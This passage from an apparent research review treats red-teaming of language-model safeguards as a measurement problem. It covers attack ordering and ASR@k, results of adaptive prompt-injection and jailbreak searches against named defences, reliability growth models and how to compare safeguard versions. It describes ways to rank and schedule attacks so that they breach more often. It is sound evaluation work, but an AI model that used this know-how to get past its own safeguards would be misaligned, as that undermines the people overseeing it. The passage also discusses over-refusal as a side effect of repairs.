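Some attackers will give up before the end of the list. *Adjustable Coins* (2020) analyses the same ordering problem with a penalty for ending without a success, which corresponds to the value of a breach here. The penalty determines where to stop but doesn't change the best order. If a breach is worth 50 to the attacker, C is not worth trying, because it costs 40 for an average gain of 25. This attacker stops after trying B and then A, with a 37% chance of success overall.

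The rule needs estimates of p, but rough ones may be enough. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (Kalagnanam and Henrion, 2013) applied the rule to motorcycle repair, where it also holds if exactly one part is faulty. With mechanics' estimates of how long each test takes and how likely each fault is, the rule cut the average time to find a fault by 14% compared with their usual sequences. It kept its advantage until the estimates were wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

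### Strategies that breach the same requests

Attack strategies are rarely independent across a list of requests, because similar ones tend to breach the same requests. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, strategy X breaches 50, Y breaches 45 of the same 50, and Z breaches 20 others. All three take the same effort. An attacker who tries them in order of success rate starts with X and Y, which together breach 50 requests, whereas X and Z would breach 70.

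A greedy order avoids this mistake by always choosing the strategy that adds the most new breaches per unit of effort. For independent strategies against one request, this matches the previous rule's order, from highest ratio to lowest. When strategies overlap, the greedy order may not be the best. Feige, Lovász and Tetali (2002), in *Approximating Min-sum Set Cover*, add up the steps at which each request is first breached. They prove that the greedy total is at most four times the smallest possible total, and that no fast algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

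The proof compares waiting times in the greedy order and the best order. If R requests remain and the greedy choice breaches X of them, no other strategy could breach more than X of those R. Even the best order therefore needs at least R ÷ 2X steps to breach half of them. The comparison loses at most a factor of two in the number of requests and another factor of two in the length of the wait.

The loss can be much smaller. In an example adapted from Feige and colleagues, one strategy breaches four requests. Four others each breach a different one of those four and one new request, and three more each breach one of the three remaining requests. Starting with the strongest strategy takes a total of 39 steps over the eleven requests, while leaving it out takes 38.

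Happach, Hellerstein and Lidbetter (2020), in *A General Framework for Approximating Min Sum Ordering Problems*, show that the factor of four also holds when strategies have different costs. The guarantee has several conditions:

- Testers know which requests each strategy breaches or, if the outcomes are random, how many new breaches to expect from it.
- Each strategy has a fixed cost, and the costs add up.
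- A strategy never adds more new breaches late in the order than it would have added earlier. A preparatory step that makes another strategy work violates this condition.
- The total covers only requests that at least one strategy can breach. Feige and colleagues prove the same factor for a total that stops once a chosen share of the requests has fallen.

The guarantee covers only the average wait. For the success rate at a particular budget, *Min-Sum Set Cover on Parallel Machines* (2026) cites a separate result. If all strategies take the same effort and the attacker can try k of them, the greedy choice breaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as many requests as the best k strategies would.

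### What the order does to the hazard

In the order C, A, B, the hazard falls from 50% to 30% to 10%, while in the order B, A, C, it rises from 10% to 30% to 50%. The safeguard is the same in both cases, so a falling hazard may mean only that the best attack went first. Selection among requests can't make the hazard rise when every attempt is alike, but putting the strongest strategy last can.

When effort is measured in cost, the cheapest way to order independent strategies is from the highest p ÷ cost to the lowest, so the hazard always falls. A skilled attacker's success curve will therefore flatten even if the safeguard never changes. The order of strategies may also affect the hazards reported in STING, where Talokar and colleagues try strategies one after another.

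Testers can separate the effect of a strategy from the effect of its position by trying every strategy on every request, in random order, without stopping at the first success. If a strategy works equally often in every position, its position had no effect. If it works less often in later positions, earlier attempts may have affected later ones, for example by causing a monitoring system to treat the account more strictly.

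### Three conventions for reporting the order

| Order | Attacker it represents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and published | Someone working through a public list | Developers can block the first entries, and the list goes out of date |
| Average over random orders | Someone with the tools but no idea which will work | Understates the threat from experienced attackers |
| Best order found on separate data | Someone who has practised on similar systems | Depends on how similar those systems were |

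Researchers already commonly choose or order attacks at random. One attack that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested picks one of eight templates at random for each attempt. *Distillability of LLM Security Logic* (2025) uses a random shuffle as the baseline for judging a predicted ranking of attack prompts.

Testers who have tried every strategy once on every request can calculate the exact average over all possible orders instead of simulating random ones. They can use the formula for ASR@k from stored attempts, with strategies in place of attempts. If 2 of 30 strategies work on a request, the chance that five strategies chosen at random include at least one of them is 1 − (25 × 24) ÷ (30 × 29), or 31%.

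*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) measured how much the order matters for a fixed library of 30 published attacks. The researchers ranked the attacks by their success rates on 50 requests, then tested that order on different requests. They compared it with a random order:

| Model | ASR@1, random | ASR@1, ranked | ASR@5, random | ASR@5, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15% | 92% | 83% | 99% |
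| Gemma-4-26B | 18% | 59% | 74% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 36% | 19% | 77% |

On GPT-5.2, the same attack library looks four times as effective at five attempts when the better attacks go first as when the order is random. The expert in FAR.AI's tests, who beat random search, had a similar advantage from experience. The paper doesn't describe averaging over several shuffles, so the random-order figures may come from a single one, and another shuffle could give quite different numbers.

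A good attack order can also become outdated when defenses change. When the researchers added Llama Guard, a model that screens for harmful content, the ranked order's ASR@5 on GPT-5.2 fell from 77% to 19%. The attack that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one ranked seventh became the most effective. A scheduler that combined the old ranking with a language model's advice and feedback from earlier requests still reached 34.6%, down from 79.8%, so part of the ranked order's 58-point drop came from the outdated order rather than the new safeguard. Testers who keep the old order will overestimate how much the safeguard helped.

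Choosing the order of strategies from the test results overstates the attack's success rate, because the top strategy's score is partly luck. For example, if 30 strategies each have a true success rate of 10% and testers try them all on the same 50 requests, the highest-scoring strategy will score about 19% on average, assuming independent results. Testers who put that strategy first and report its score as ASR@1 would nearly double the 10% expected on new requests. If they instead pick the best order for each request separately, ASR@1 becomes the share of requests on which at least one strategy succeeded, which no real attacker could achieve on the first try without knowing the results beforehand.

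### Attackers who learn

An attacker who learns from responses changes the order of strategies along the way, so there is no single order to publish. In the simplest case, the attacker sets an order for each request and revises it for the next, so the result also depends on the order of the requests. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* ran two learning schedulers on five orderings of the same requests. ASR@5 varied by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and safeguard, for the scheduler that learned only from successes and failures, and by no more than 2 points for the one with a language model's advice.

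A badly chosen order can lower the success rate much more. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) looked for an order that would mislead a learner that tests all the attacks first and then commits to one. On Llama 3.1 70B, this learner committed to an attack with a success rate of only 5.1%. A learner that kept revising its choices reached 67.2% with the same order.

Other attackers use each response to write the next prompt. Testers can't shuffle the attempts from such a run, because later prompts depend on earlier responses, so the formula for ASR@k from stored attempts doesn't apply within a run. Testers can instead start each run afresh and plot the share of runs that have produced a breach by each level of effort. They also have to state what the attacker could see, such as the model's replies or a filter's scores.

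### The Attacker Moves Second

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the tests mentioned earlier, in which attackers of this kind got past most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, from three kinds of automated attack and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Against one defence, MetaSecAlign, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and an automated search succeeded 96% of the time.

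The search succeeded against a defence called MELON 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew its full design.

The results for GPT-5 Mini show how little a fixed attack can reveal. Each search had up to 800 queries to find a working prompt injection in a given scenario.

| Defence on GPT-5 Mini | Fixed attack | Search, within 800 queries | Median queries in breached scenarios |
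|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack scored zero even with no defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. The search results suggest that Spotlighting and PIGuard helped and PromptGuard did not.

The medians exclude failed searches, as Topol's did. Fewer than half of the scenarios with Spotlighting or PIGuard produced a breach, so the median over all scenarios is more than 800 queries for each defence. The reported medians ranged from 13 to 110 queries across all the models and defences in this comparison.

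Nasr and colleagues also compared the search with people on 29 shared scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while each scenario had at least one person who succeeded. This compares one run of the search with up to several hundred people, and the researchers expect the search to do better with repeated runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two.

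Success rates per submission from the contest are harder to interpret. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it, but the defence may not have made the model weaker. The contest rewarded short prompts, so people had reason to keep trimming prompts that already worked, and the success rate partly reflects how long they kept doing so.

Nasr and colleagues say they aimed to find out whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. Following the tradition in computer security, they assume an attacker with ample resources. That assumption works for testing claims that a defence stops attacks altogether, and their results refute several such claims. It is less useful to a developer who wants to know whether a defence makes attacks take ten times as much effort. The researchers accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attackers,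 and they warn against using their figures to compare defences.

*IH-Challenge* (2026) measured both success and effort when 127 paid participants attacked GPT-5 Mini and a version given extra training on which instructions to obey. With the extra training, the share of tasks breached fell from 36.2% to 11.7%, while the average number of attempts per task rose from 33 to 52. Attempts per breached task therefore rose roughly fivefold, from about 91 to about 448. The fall in success is convincing because the attackers made more attempts and still breached fewer tasks. The fivefold increase is less certain because it depends on when people gave up.

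### Whether anyone can repeat an adaptive test

The main objection to adaptive tests is that they are hard to repeat. Their results depend on the testers' skill, and people who have beaten a defence once can't unlearn how they did it. Automated attacks can be hard to repeat too. Nasr and colleagues found that results varied widely between runs of their search, and another of their attacks used a private model without safety training. If a later team gets a lower success rate, it may have a better defence or just a weaker attack.

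Fixed tests are easier to repeat, but they only measure resistance to known attacks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims, because tests without it systematically overestimate how well defences hold up. A fixed list of attacks run in a fixed order can still show whether an update has reopened an old weakness, while an adaptive test can show how much effort a new attack requires.

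Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that no standard adaptive protocol exists for defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model. They tested one such defence, Progent, on a small open model. Averaged over three runs, Progent cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their hand-written adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. An attacker could have kept using the fixed attack, so 4.2% is the better estimate of the remaining risk. Because the adaptive attack was no stronger than the fixed one, the test is weak evidence of how Progent would perform against a capable adaptive attacker. The researchers describe the result as a single small-scale data point.

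Repeating the runs is necessary but not enough, because an attacker that learns can settle on the same weakness every time. In all three runs reported in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an automated attacker's prompts had become 37% to 39% less varied by the twelfth round, while its success rate had risen. The experiment's stopping time depended on the data, and the decline in variety was smaller when the researchers compared prompts of similar length. Even so, an attacker that repeats one successful idea can have a high success rate while leaving most of the safeguard untested.

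## Reliability growth models for safeguards repaired during testing

Developers usually change a safeguard while a red team is attacking it. They may retrain the model or add a filter when the team reports a weakness, and the team then attacks the altered safeguard. Survival analysis doesn't suit such a test because it models the time to the first breach of a target that stays the same until then. A reliability growth model follows one safeguard through a series of breaches and repairs, and estimates how quickly breaches are becoming rarer.

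These models come from engineering. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of how the US military uses them, describes a "test, analyze, and fix" cycle. Engineers run a new system until it fails, look for the cause, change the design and run it again. For a safeguard, hours of attack can take the place of running time, as Littlewood and colleagues proposed. The main quantity is the breach rate, the expected number of breaches per hour at a given point in the test. One divided by this rate is the mean time between breaches.

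### From Duane's line to the Crow-AMSAA model

In 1964, an engineer named Duane plotted the failures of some complex aircraft accessories during their development. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the total number of failures rose roughly in a straight line as test time accumulated. For breaches, such a line means that

expected breaches by time t = λ × t^β

λ sets the scale, and β determines whether breaches arrive at a steady rate (β = 1), slow down (β < 1) or speed up because the safeguard is getting worse (β > 1). At β = 0.5, for example, doubling the total number of breaches takes four times as many hours. The growth slope, 1 − β, is typically between 0.3 and 0.6 in industrial tests, according to *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency.

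Duane's line makes no allowance for chance. As ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a software manual, points out, engineers can't use it to test whether an apparent improvement is only luck. Crow supplied the missing statistics in the 1970s while working on US Army systems, and the result is called the Crow-AMSAA model after the Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity. It assumes that the number of breaches between times t₁ and t₂ has a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent events, with a mean of

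λ × (t₂^β − t₁^β)

It also assumes that counts in separate periods are independent. The breach rate at time t is λ × β × t^(β − 1).

Under this formula the safeguard improves continuously, even in hours when nobody changes it, but real repairs change the failure rate in steps. The US Department of Defense's reliability growth handbook, *MIL-HDBK-189C*, therefore treats the smooth curve as an approximation to a staircase, with a constant failure rate between repairs. The approximation is poor if a repair causes a large jump, and according to the handbook, the model is meant for use within one phase of testing, not across several.

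The handbook also has a version for testing in separate trials, which would suit a red team that counts attempts instead of hours. A team that knows only how many breaches it found each week can use a third version, which needs data from at least three periods, two of them with failures.

### Five breaches in 500 hours

Suppose, with invented figures, that a red team spends 500 hours attacking a safeguard and breaches it after 5, 20, 60, 150 and 400 hours. The developer repairs each weakness straight away. For n breaches at times tᵢ in a test of length T, the standard estimates are

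β = n ÷ [sum of ln(T ÷ tᵢ)]

λ = n ÷ T^β

current breach rate = β × n ÷ T

The five logarithms are 4.61, 3.22, 2.12, 1.20 and 0.22, which sum to 11.37. Dividing 5 by 11.37 gives a β of about 0.44, so breaches are becoming less frequent. The current breach rate is 0.44 × 5 ÷ 500, or 0.0044 per hour, and the mean time between breaches is about 227 hours. The plain average, 500 hours divided by five breaches, is only 100 hours because it gives the original, weaker safeguard as much weight as the repaired one.

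The estimate of 227 hours is very uncertain. The formula for β gives slightly too high a value on average, which NIST corrects by using n − 1 in place of n. This lowers β to 0.35 and raises the current mean time to 284 hours. NIST's approximate formula gives a 90% interval of 81 to 988 hours around that figure. The upper end is about twelve times the lower, and the interval includes the plain average of 100 hours. In a US Department of Defense example with 45 failures, the 90% interval runs from 5.7 to 11.9 hours, a factor of about two.

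The five breaches are stronger evidence that the safeguard improved than of how reliable it is now. If the breach rate had stayed constant, breaches would have come this early in the test only about 1.2% of the time, by the usual measure of trend. But the red team attacked the final version for just 100 hours, without a breach. Those hours alone show with 95% confidence only that its mean time between breaches is more than 33 hours. Any stronger claim depends on assuming that the final version continues the trend of the earlier ones.

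The estimate also depends more on the start of the test than on the end. If the first breach had come after one hour instead of five, the uncorrected estimate would rise from 227 to 260 hours. If the last breach had come after 490 hours instead of 400, the estimate would fall only to 223, although a breach ten hours before the end would be much more worrying. The first hours of a red-team exercise are the least typical, since testers may still be setting up their tools or may arrive with an attack that worked elsewhere.

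The handbook recommends checking the fit with the Cramér-von Mises statistic, which measures the distance between the observed breach times and those the model predicts. In the example, the statistic is 0.03, far below the 0.199 at which testers would reject the model at 5% significance. This is weak support for the model, because many curves fit five points well.

### Finite faults, diminishing returns and harmful repairs

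Software engineers have other models of how failures become rarer. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) reviews several of them for use on AI.

The Goel-Okumoto model assumes a finite stock of faults. If a is the expected number of faults at the start and b is the rate at which testers find each one, then

expected breaches by time t = a × (1 − e^(−bt))

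In this model, developers repair every fault perfectly as soon as testers find it. The breach rate is therefore b times the expected number of faults left, and the total number of breaches levels off at a. This is the most optimistic of the models, since enough testing would leave a safeguard that nobody could breach.

The Musa-Okumoto model assumes diminishing returns instead:

expected breaches by time t = (1 ÷ θ) × ln(1 + λ₀ × θ × t)

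The breach rate starts at λ₀, and each expected breach, with its repair, multiplies it by e^(−θ), so later repairs reduce the rate by less in absolute terms. According to the National Research Council, this is plausible because a fault that causes many failures is likely to appear early, and removing it brings a large gain. The total number of breaches grows more and more slowly but never levels off.

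The table shows these models fitted by maximum likelihood, that is, with the parameter values that make the five invented breach times most probable.

| Model | Current mean time between breaches | Expected breaches in the next 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 100 hours | 5 |
| Crow-AMSAA | 227 hours | 1.8 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 397 hours | 0.9 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 926 hours | 0.15 |

A developer who chose Goel-Okumoto would conclude that the safeguard was almost free of faults, while one who chose Crow-AMSAA would expect about two more breaches. The data can't show which model is right, because the observed times are only about 2.2 times as probable under the best-fitting of the three growth models as under the worst. The interval of 81 to 988 hours assumes the Crow-AMSAA model, so it doesn't include this uncertainty.

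All three growth models have a breach rate that can only fall if the safeguard is improving. Littlewood and Verrall's model of 1973 allows for a repair that does harm. The time to the i-th breach, counted from the previous repair, is exponentially distributed, but its rate is itself random. The rate comes from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, with a shape α and a second parameter ψ(i) that grows with i if repairs generally help. On average, the i-th wait is

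ψ(i) ÷ (α − 1)

provided that α is greater than 1.

Suppose α is 2 and a repair raises ψ from 100 to 150 (invented figures). The expected wait for the next breach rises from 100 to 150 hours, but because each rate is a separate random draw, there is a 35% chance that the repair has made the breach rate higher than before. This seems more realistic for retraining a language model than assuming that every repair works. The model still requires the developer to assume a form for ψ(i), and a handful of breaches gives little information about that form.

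### Whether breaches follow such laws

Engineers have many records of equipment under repair, but reliability growth models don't always fit even these. Jones examined 14 sets of failure data in *Modeling Reliability Growth*, a NASA paper presented in 2025, and found no growth in four. In the others, the failure rate usually fell during the first quarter or half of the test, over about six failures, and then stayed constant. A power law predicts that the rate will keep falling for as long as testing continues.

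The National Research Council accepts growth models for planning tests, and for tracking a system's current reliability if engineers check the assumptions. It does not support using them to forecast later reliability without thorough validation, and it expects that validation would usually show the forecasts failing beyond the very near future. This caution applies to the table's forecasts for the next 500 hours.

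Security adds the further question of whether successful attacks arrive like accidental failures. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *Security intrusion process*, invited undergraduates to attack a real distributed computer system and recorded what they did. From this and similar experiments they proposed that an attacker goes through three phases:

- In the learning phase, breaches are rare and owe more to luck than to skill.
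- In the standard attack phase, attackers use methods they know, and breaches are much more frequent.
- In the innovative attack phase, attackers have to find new methods, and breaches become rare again.

The times between breaches in the standard phase looked roughly exponentially distributed, as expected if the breach rate were constant. The researchers' second 1997 article, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, concludes that ordinary reliability models might therefore apply to security. The 1996 thesis on such experiments is more cautious about a constant rate.

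An exponential pattern in the middle phase supports only the simplest of these models, the one with no growth. The other two phases are a problem for growth models. If attackers run out of standard methods, breaches will become rarer even without repairs, and a Crow-AMSAA fit would show the safeguard improving. The learning phase has the opposite effect, since breaches become more frequent at first, whereas the Crow-AMSAA rate with β below 1 is highest at the start. Some growth models, such as the Gompertz model in Hong and colleagues' review, have an S-shaped curve that allows for a slow start, but they need an extra parameter and therefore more data.

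*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) covered every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A log-normal distribution fitted the time between intrusions better than an exponential one did. For the time to the first intrusion, a Pareto distribution, which allows for some very long waits, also fitted better than an exponential one.

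These results don't rule out a constant rate for each computer. If every machine has its own constant rate and those rates follow a gamma distribution, the waits across all machines follow a form of the Pareto distribution. The combined distribution can look quite unlike that of any single machine, as it can when requests vary in difficulty. Littlewood and Verrall's model uses the same mathematics.

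Holm also found that the time to compromise tended to fall with each successive intrusion, the opposite of reliability growth. Intruders may leave a machine weaker, or its owner may not repair it properly. The trend may also reflect selection, because only the most exposed machines reach a fifth or tenth intrusion. The study also measured calendar time rather than attackers' effort, so the shorter times may mean only that some machines attracted more attacks.

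Students attacking one system and intruders attacking a quarter of a million machines both differ from a red team working on a language model, so neither study provides a law that the red team can apply. *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009), a survey of research from 1981 to 2008, also found that most methods of quantifying security had unclear validity, because researchers had seldom compared them with data from systems in use, and many had borrowed their assumptions from other fields, including reliability engineering.

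### Growth models fitted to AI systems

Researchers have fitted growth models to a few AI systems. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a September 2026 review by Pan, Hong and Xie, describes one study of image classifiers under attack and several analyses of self-driving cars.

In the image study, Faddi and others (2025) trained a classifier on small photographs and attacked it with two standard methods that alter the pixels slightly. They counted the misclassified images as they retrained the classifier and fitted growth models to the counts. The growth models matched the counts more closely when they included the conditions of each round, such as attack strength. Accuracy sometimes fell during retraining before it recovered.

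This is the closest published case to a safeguard under repair, because the failures came from deliberate attacks and the repairs consisted of retraining. However, the researchers chose the attack methods and strengths in advance, whereas a red team would have changed its approach when the old one stopped working.

The driving data come from public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. A failure is a disengagement, when the car leaves its self-driving mode. The records include the miles driven each month, so analysts can calculate a rate. Pan and colleagues estimated how the number of disengagements per mile changed from month to month at four companies:

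| Company | Disengagements | Estimated change in rate per month | Clear evidence of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | −2.1% | No |
| Cruise | 154 | −7.0% | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | −13.6% | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | +0.8% | No |

Waymo had the most data, but its trend was unclear. The variance of its monthly counts was about twice what a Poisson distribution predicts, perhaps because the mix of routes or vehicles changed. Accounting for this extra variation widened the standard error by about 40%, so the weakly favourable trend could have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues report an earlier analysis of the same records by individual vehicle and describe Waymo as improving. Two reasonable analyses of 224 failures support different conclusions, which is a reason to avoid firm claims based on only five failures.

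Breaches are likely to cluster even more than disengagements. A tester who discovers that a model mishandles some kind of prompt may find several breaches in an afternoon, after weeks with none. The Crow-AMSAA model would treat them as independent events and give an interval that is too narrow.

Pan and colleagues say that the same reliability growth models would work for AI agents that use tools, but that the necessary records are missing. Collections of incident reports describe what went wrong but not how many tasks the agents performed, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Analysts would need a record of each failure, along with the amount of use, the version of the system and the repairs made.

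*Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) comes close to such a record for one project, although its failures are ordinary software faults, not breaches. It logs 85 failures in 78,933 calls to the software that stores an agent's memory, over about two months. The first five days produced 54 of the failures, and the rate then dropped, as a growth model would predict. After three weeks without a failure, however, a new problem with unusual characters in the text caused 14 more. All 85 failures fell into four families of related faults, so counting them as 85 independent events would greatly overstate the evidence.

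No one appears to have published a growth model fitted to jailbreaks or other red-team results for language models. A red team could in principle collect the data without much difficulty by logging all its hours of attack, including those that produced no breach, along with the time and cause of every breach and the time of every repair. Bug bounties, in which developers pay outsiders for each weakness they report, record the breaches and often the repairs, but usually not the hours spent by people who found nothing.

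### Where breaches differ from faults

Growth models assume that repairs are the only thing that changes between tests. In an example from the National Research Council, engineers test and repair a system at low temperatures, then test it at high ones. The system may fail more often in the second test, even though it has fewer faults. The inputs to a language model are even less stable. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes them as a changing distribution over users, intentions, languages and contexts.

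Attackers also choose their inputs. Repairing a weakness reduces accidental failures in proportion to how often ordinary use triggered it, but it may only redirect attackers' effort. Suppose ordinary prompts trigger one weakness in a safeguard 90 times a month and another 10 times (invented figures). Repairing the first cuts accidental failures by 90%, but it does nothing against an attacker who knows about the second, and attackers who relied on the first will look for others.

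A safeguard can also appear to grow more reliable because the red team is running out of ideas, as in the innovative phase that Jonsson and Olovsson proposed. To separate this effect from the effect of repairs, some testers can keep attacking a copy of the original safeguard. If they also find new weaknesses more and more slowly, the repairs don't explain all of the apparent growth. Bringing in a new team near the end takes less work, but its members may differ in skill from the original testers.

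Repairs to safeguards are harder to verify than repairs to conventional software. A fault in ordinary code causes the same failure whenever the program runs under the same conditions, so engineers can check a repair by repeating the input that caused the failure. A language model may refuse an attack by chance. If an attack succeeded 10% of the time before a repair, a single refusal afterwards is almost no evidence that the repair worked, and testers would need 29 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate had fallen. Retraining can also reopen weaknesses closed in earlier rounds, so testers would have to repeat this check for old attacks as well as the latest one. The Goel-Okumoto model does not account for reopened faults. The Littlewood-Verrall model allows a repair to make things worse, but it can't identify which old attack works again.

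At the other extreme, one repair may close a whole class of weaknesses. *ARES* (2026), an automated system that attacks a language model and then repairs it, found vulnerabilities at a rate of 63.5% before one round of repair and 4.3% afterwards. The remaining failures were different in kind and often involved complex reasoning or ambiguous requests. The Crow-AMSAA model can't fit such a sudden drop, and two rounds of testing are too few to fit any curve. If the second round used much the same attacks as the first, the 4.3% is also weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar ones.

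ARES adds that removing the last few failures would typically make the AI model refuse many harmless requests. A growth model that counts only breaches would record this as progress, and would give a perfect growth curve to an AI model that refused everything. Testers therefore need to track refusals of harmless requests alongside the breach rate.

New attack methods are the most serious difficulty for any reliability growth model that assumes a finite number of faults. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that no finite list of repairs can make a language model reliable in an unlimited domain that keeps producing new kinds of failure. The list may be finite for a fixed and narrow use. The Goel-Okumoto model could therefore be reasonable for a customer-service agent with three tools, but it is hard to justify for a general-purpose chatbot.

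Hong and colleagues suggest that some errors in AI systems may be part of the algorithm and impossible to remove, so reliability might not approach 100% however long testing lasts. They cite Bastani and Chen, who in 1990 proposed adding two streams of failures, one that declines with repair and one that stays constant. For a safeguard, the constant stream would set a minimum breach rate, much like the minimum Jones found in equipment. Testers would need a long test to estimate it, because early breaches come mostly from the declining stream.

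A constant stream doesn't describe a sudden discovery either. In the invented example, suppose someone publishes a new attack method just after the 500th hour and the red team uses it to breach the safeguard at 510, 520 and 530 hours. At 540 hours, a Crow-AMSAA fit to all eight breaches gives a β of 0.67 and a current mean time between breaches of about 100 hours. The fit still indicates an improving safeguard, even though the new method is producing a breach every ten hours.

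Testers usually begin a new test phase after any large change to the attacks or the safeguard. Each phase then has fewer breaches, often too few to fit a curve. Growth models therefore suit long campaigns in which the repairs are small, the mix of attacks stays steady, and testers find dozens of breaches with separate causes. When a developer replaces a safeguard with a new design, as Anthropic has done with its successive classifiers, testers learn more by measuring an effort-to-breach curve for each version.

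## Comparing versions of a safeguard

When one version of a safeguard has a lower effort-to-breach curve than another, the safeguard explains the gap only if nothing else changed between the tests. Testers often attack the newer version months later, with different requests, a different judge and more experience, any of which can shift the curve.

### Keeping the rest of the test the same

Testers should use the same requests, judge, attempt budget and pool of attacks for both versions. They should also attack both during the same weeks, because new attacks keep appearing in public. They should hide from the judge which version produced each reply.

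Testing both versions on the same pool of attacks still overstates the improvement if the developer trained the new version on that pool. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of the attacks in the pool succeed against the old version and 2% against the new one. Testers then write new attacks, and 30% succeed against the old version and 24% against the new one. The success rate fell by a factor of 15 on the attacks used in training, but by only a fifth on the new attacks.

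Fresh attacks can also bias the comparison against the new version. If testers develop them by probing only that version, the attacks will fit its weaknesses and may fail against the old version even if it is no more robust. Testers can avoid this by spending equal effort on attacks against each version and then running every attack on both. They should also rerun old attacks on the old version, since many attacks that succeed once fail when repeated against the same model.

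Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe running into this problem at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Their safeguard consists of classifiers, which are separate models that screen prompts and replies. They replayed a sample of prompts from a red-teaming contest against several systems. About 14% succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% when a classifier also screened prompts, and 0.5% when another screened replies as well. Even fewer succeeded against an improved version of the classifiers, but the researchers warn that contestants had not been attacking that version. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of the prompts, probably because contestants had heavily disguised their questions to get past the classifiers.

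A fair comparison also has to account for how often each version refuses harmless requests. The version in the contest would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, and the improved one about 1.7%. Before attacking the two versions, testers can set both to refuse the same share of harmless requests.

Results should be broken down by domain as well, since the change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 helped in biology but not elsewhere.

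### Testers who learn between versions

Testers who attack the old version first apply what they learned to the new one, which makes the new one look weaker than it is. The simplest remedy is to assign each tester at random to just one version. This avoids the problem, but testers differ so much in skill that a small group may give a misleading result.

In a crossover design, every tester attacks both versions, and chance decides which comes first. Each tester then serves as their own comparison. Suppose that a breach takes 10 hours on the old version and 40 on the new one, and that practice on either version halves the time needed on the other (invented figures):

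| Group | Attacked first | Attacked second | New version's time ÷ old version's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old version, 10 hours | New version, 20 hours | 2 |
| 2 | New version, 40 hours | Old version, 5 hours | 8 |

The two groups measure ratios of 2 and 8. The geometric mean, √(2 × 8), equals the true ratio of 4 because learning halves one ratio and doubles the other, so the two effects cancel out.

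The effects of learning don't cancel if testers learn more from one version than from the other, which is likely with safeguards. An attack that beats the new version may beat the old one immediately. If group 2 then needs only six minutes on the old version, its ratio is 400 and the geometric mean is about 28. Comparing only the times for the version each group attacked first still gives 40 ÷ 10, or 4, because neither group had learned anything yet. Testers should therefore report this first-version ratio alongside the geometric mean, and rely on the first-version ratio if the two disagree.

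Automated attackers are easier to handle, because testers can erase the program's memory before each run.

### Tests for a difference between two curves

A log-rank test works best when the hazard on one version is a constant multiple of the hazard on the other. In that case the hazard ratio is also a reasonable measure of the size of the difference, subject to the earlier warnings about selection. If the ratio changes with effort, a difference in restricted means is safer. The restricted mean is the average number of attempts on a request before one succeeds, with each count capped at the attempt budget.

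When both versions face the same requests, the analysis should pair their results by request. Testers can stratify the log-rank test or the Cox model by request. For restricted means, they can resample the requests with replacement, keeping both versions' results for each request, and see how much the difference in means varies between samples.

All of these methods work poorly when the curves cross. Safeguard P, from the earlier example, fails on 50 of 100 requests at the first attempt and on no others after that, while Q fails on 91 at the tenth attempt. These patterns are very different, yet a log-rank test gives p ≈ 0.20. P has 25 more breaches than expected at the first attempt and about 30 fewer than expected at the tenth, so the differences nearly cancel.

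The restricted mean separates P and Q, but which one comes out ahead depends on the budget. Over ten attempts, requests last an average of 4.1 attempts longer on Q. If the testers extended the budget to a hundred attempts and found no more breaches, requests would last about 33 attempts longer on P. No single number can rank the two versions, because Q is better against people who give up after a few tries and P is better against people who persist. When curves cross like this, testers should publish both, say where they cross, and give the chance of a breach at two or three budgets that they chose before the test.

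The precision of a comparison depends on the number of breaches, not the number of attempts. With equal numbers of requests on each version, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a given hazard ratio if the total number of breaches on both versions is about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln of the hazard ratio)²

Detecting a halving of the hazard takes about 65 breaches (31.4 ÷ 0.48). Detecting a 25% cut takes about 380. Detecting a tenfold cut takes only about nine, based on an exact calculation that assumes equal effort on both versions.

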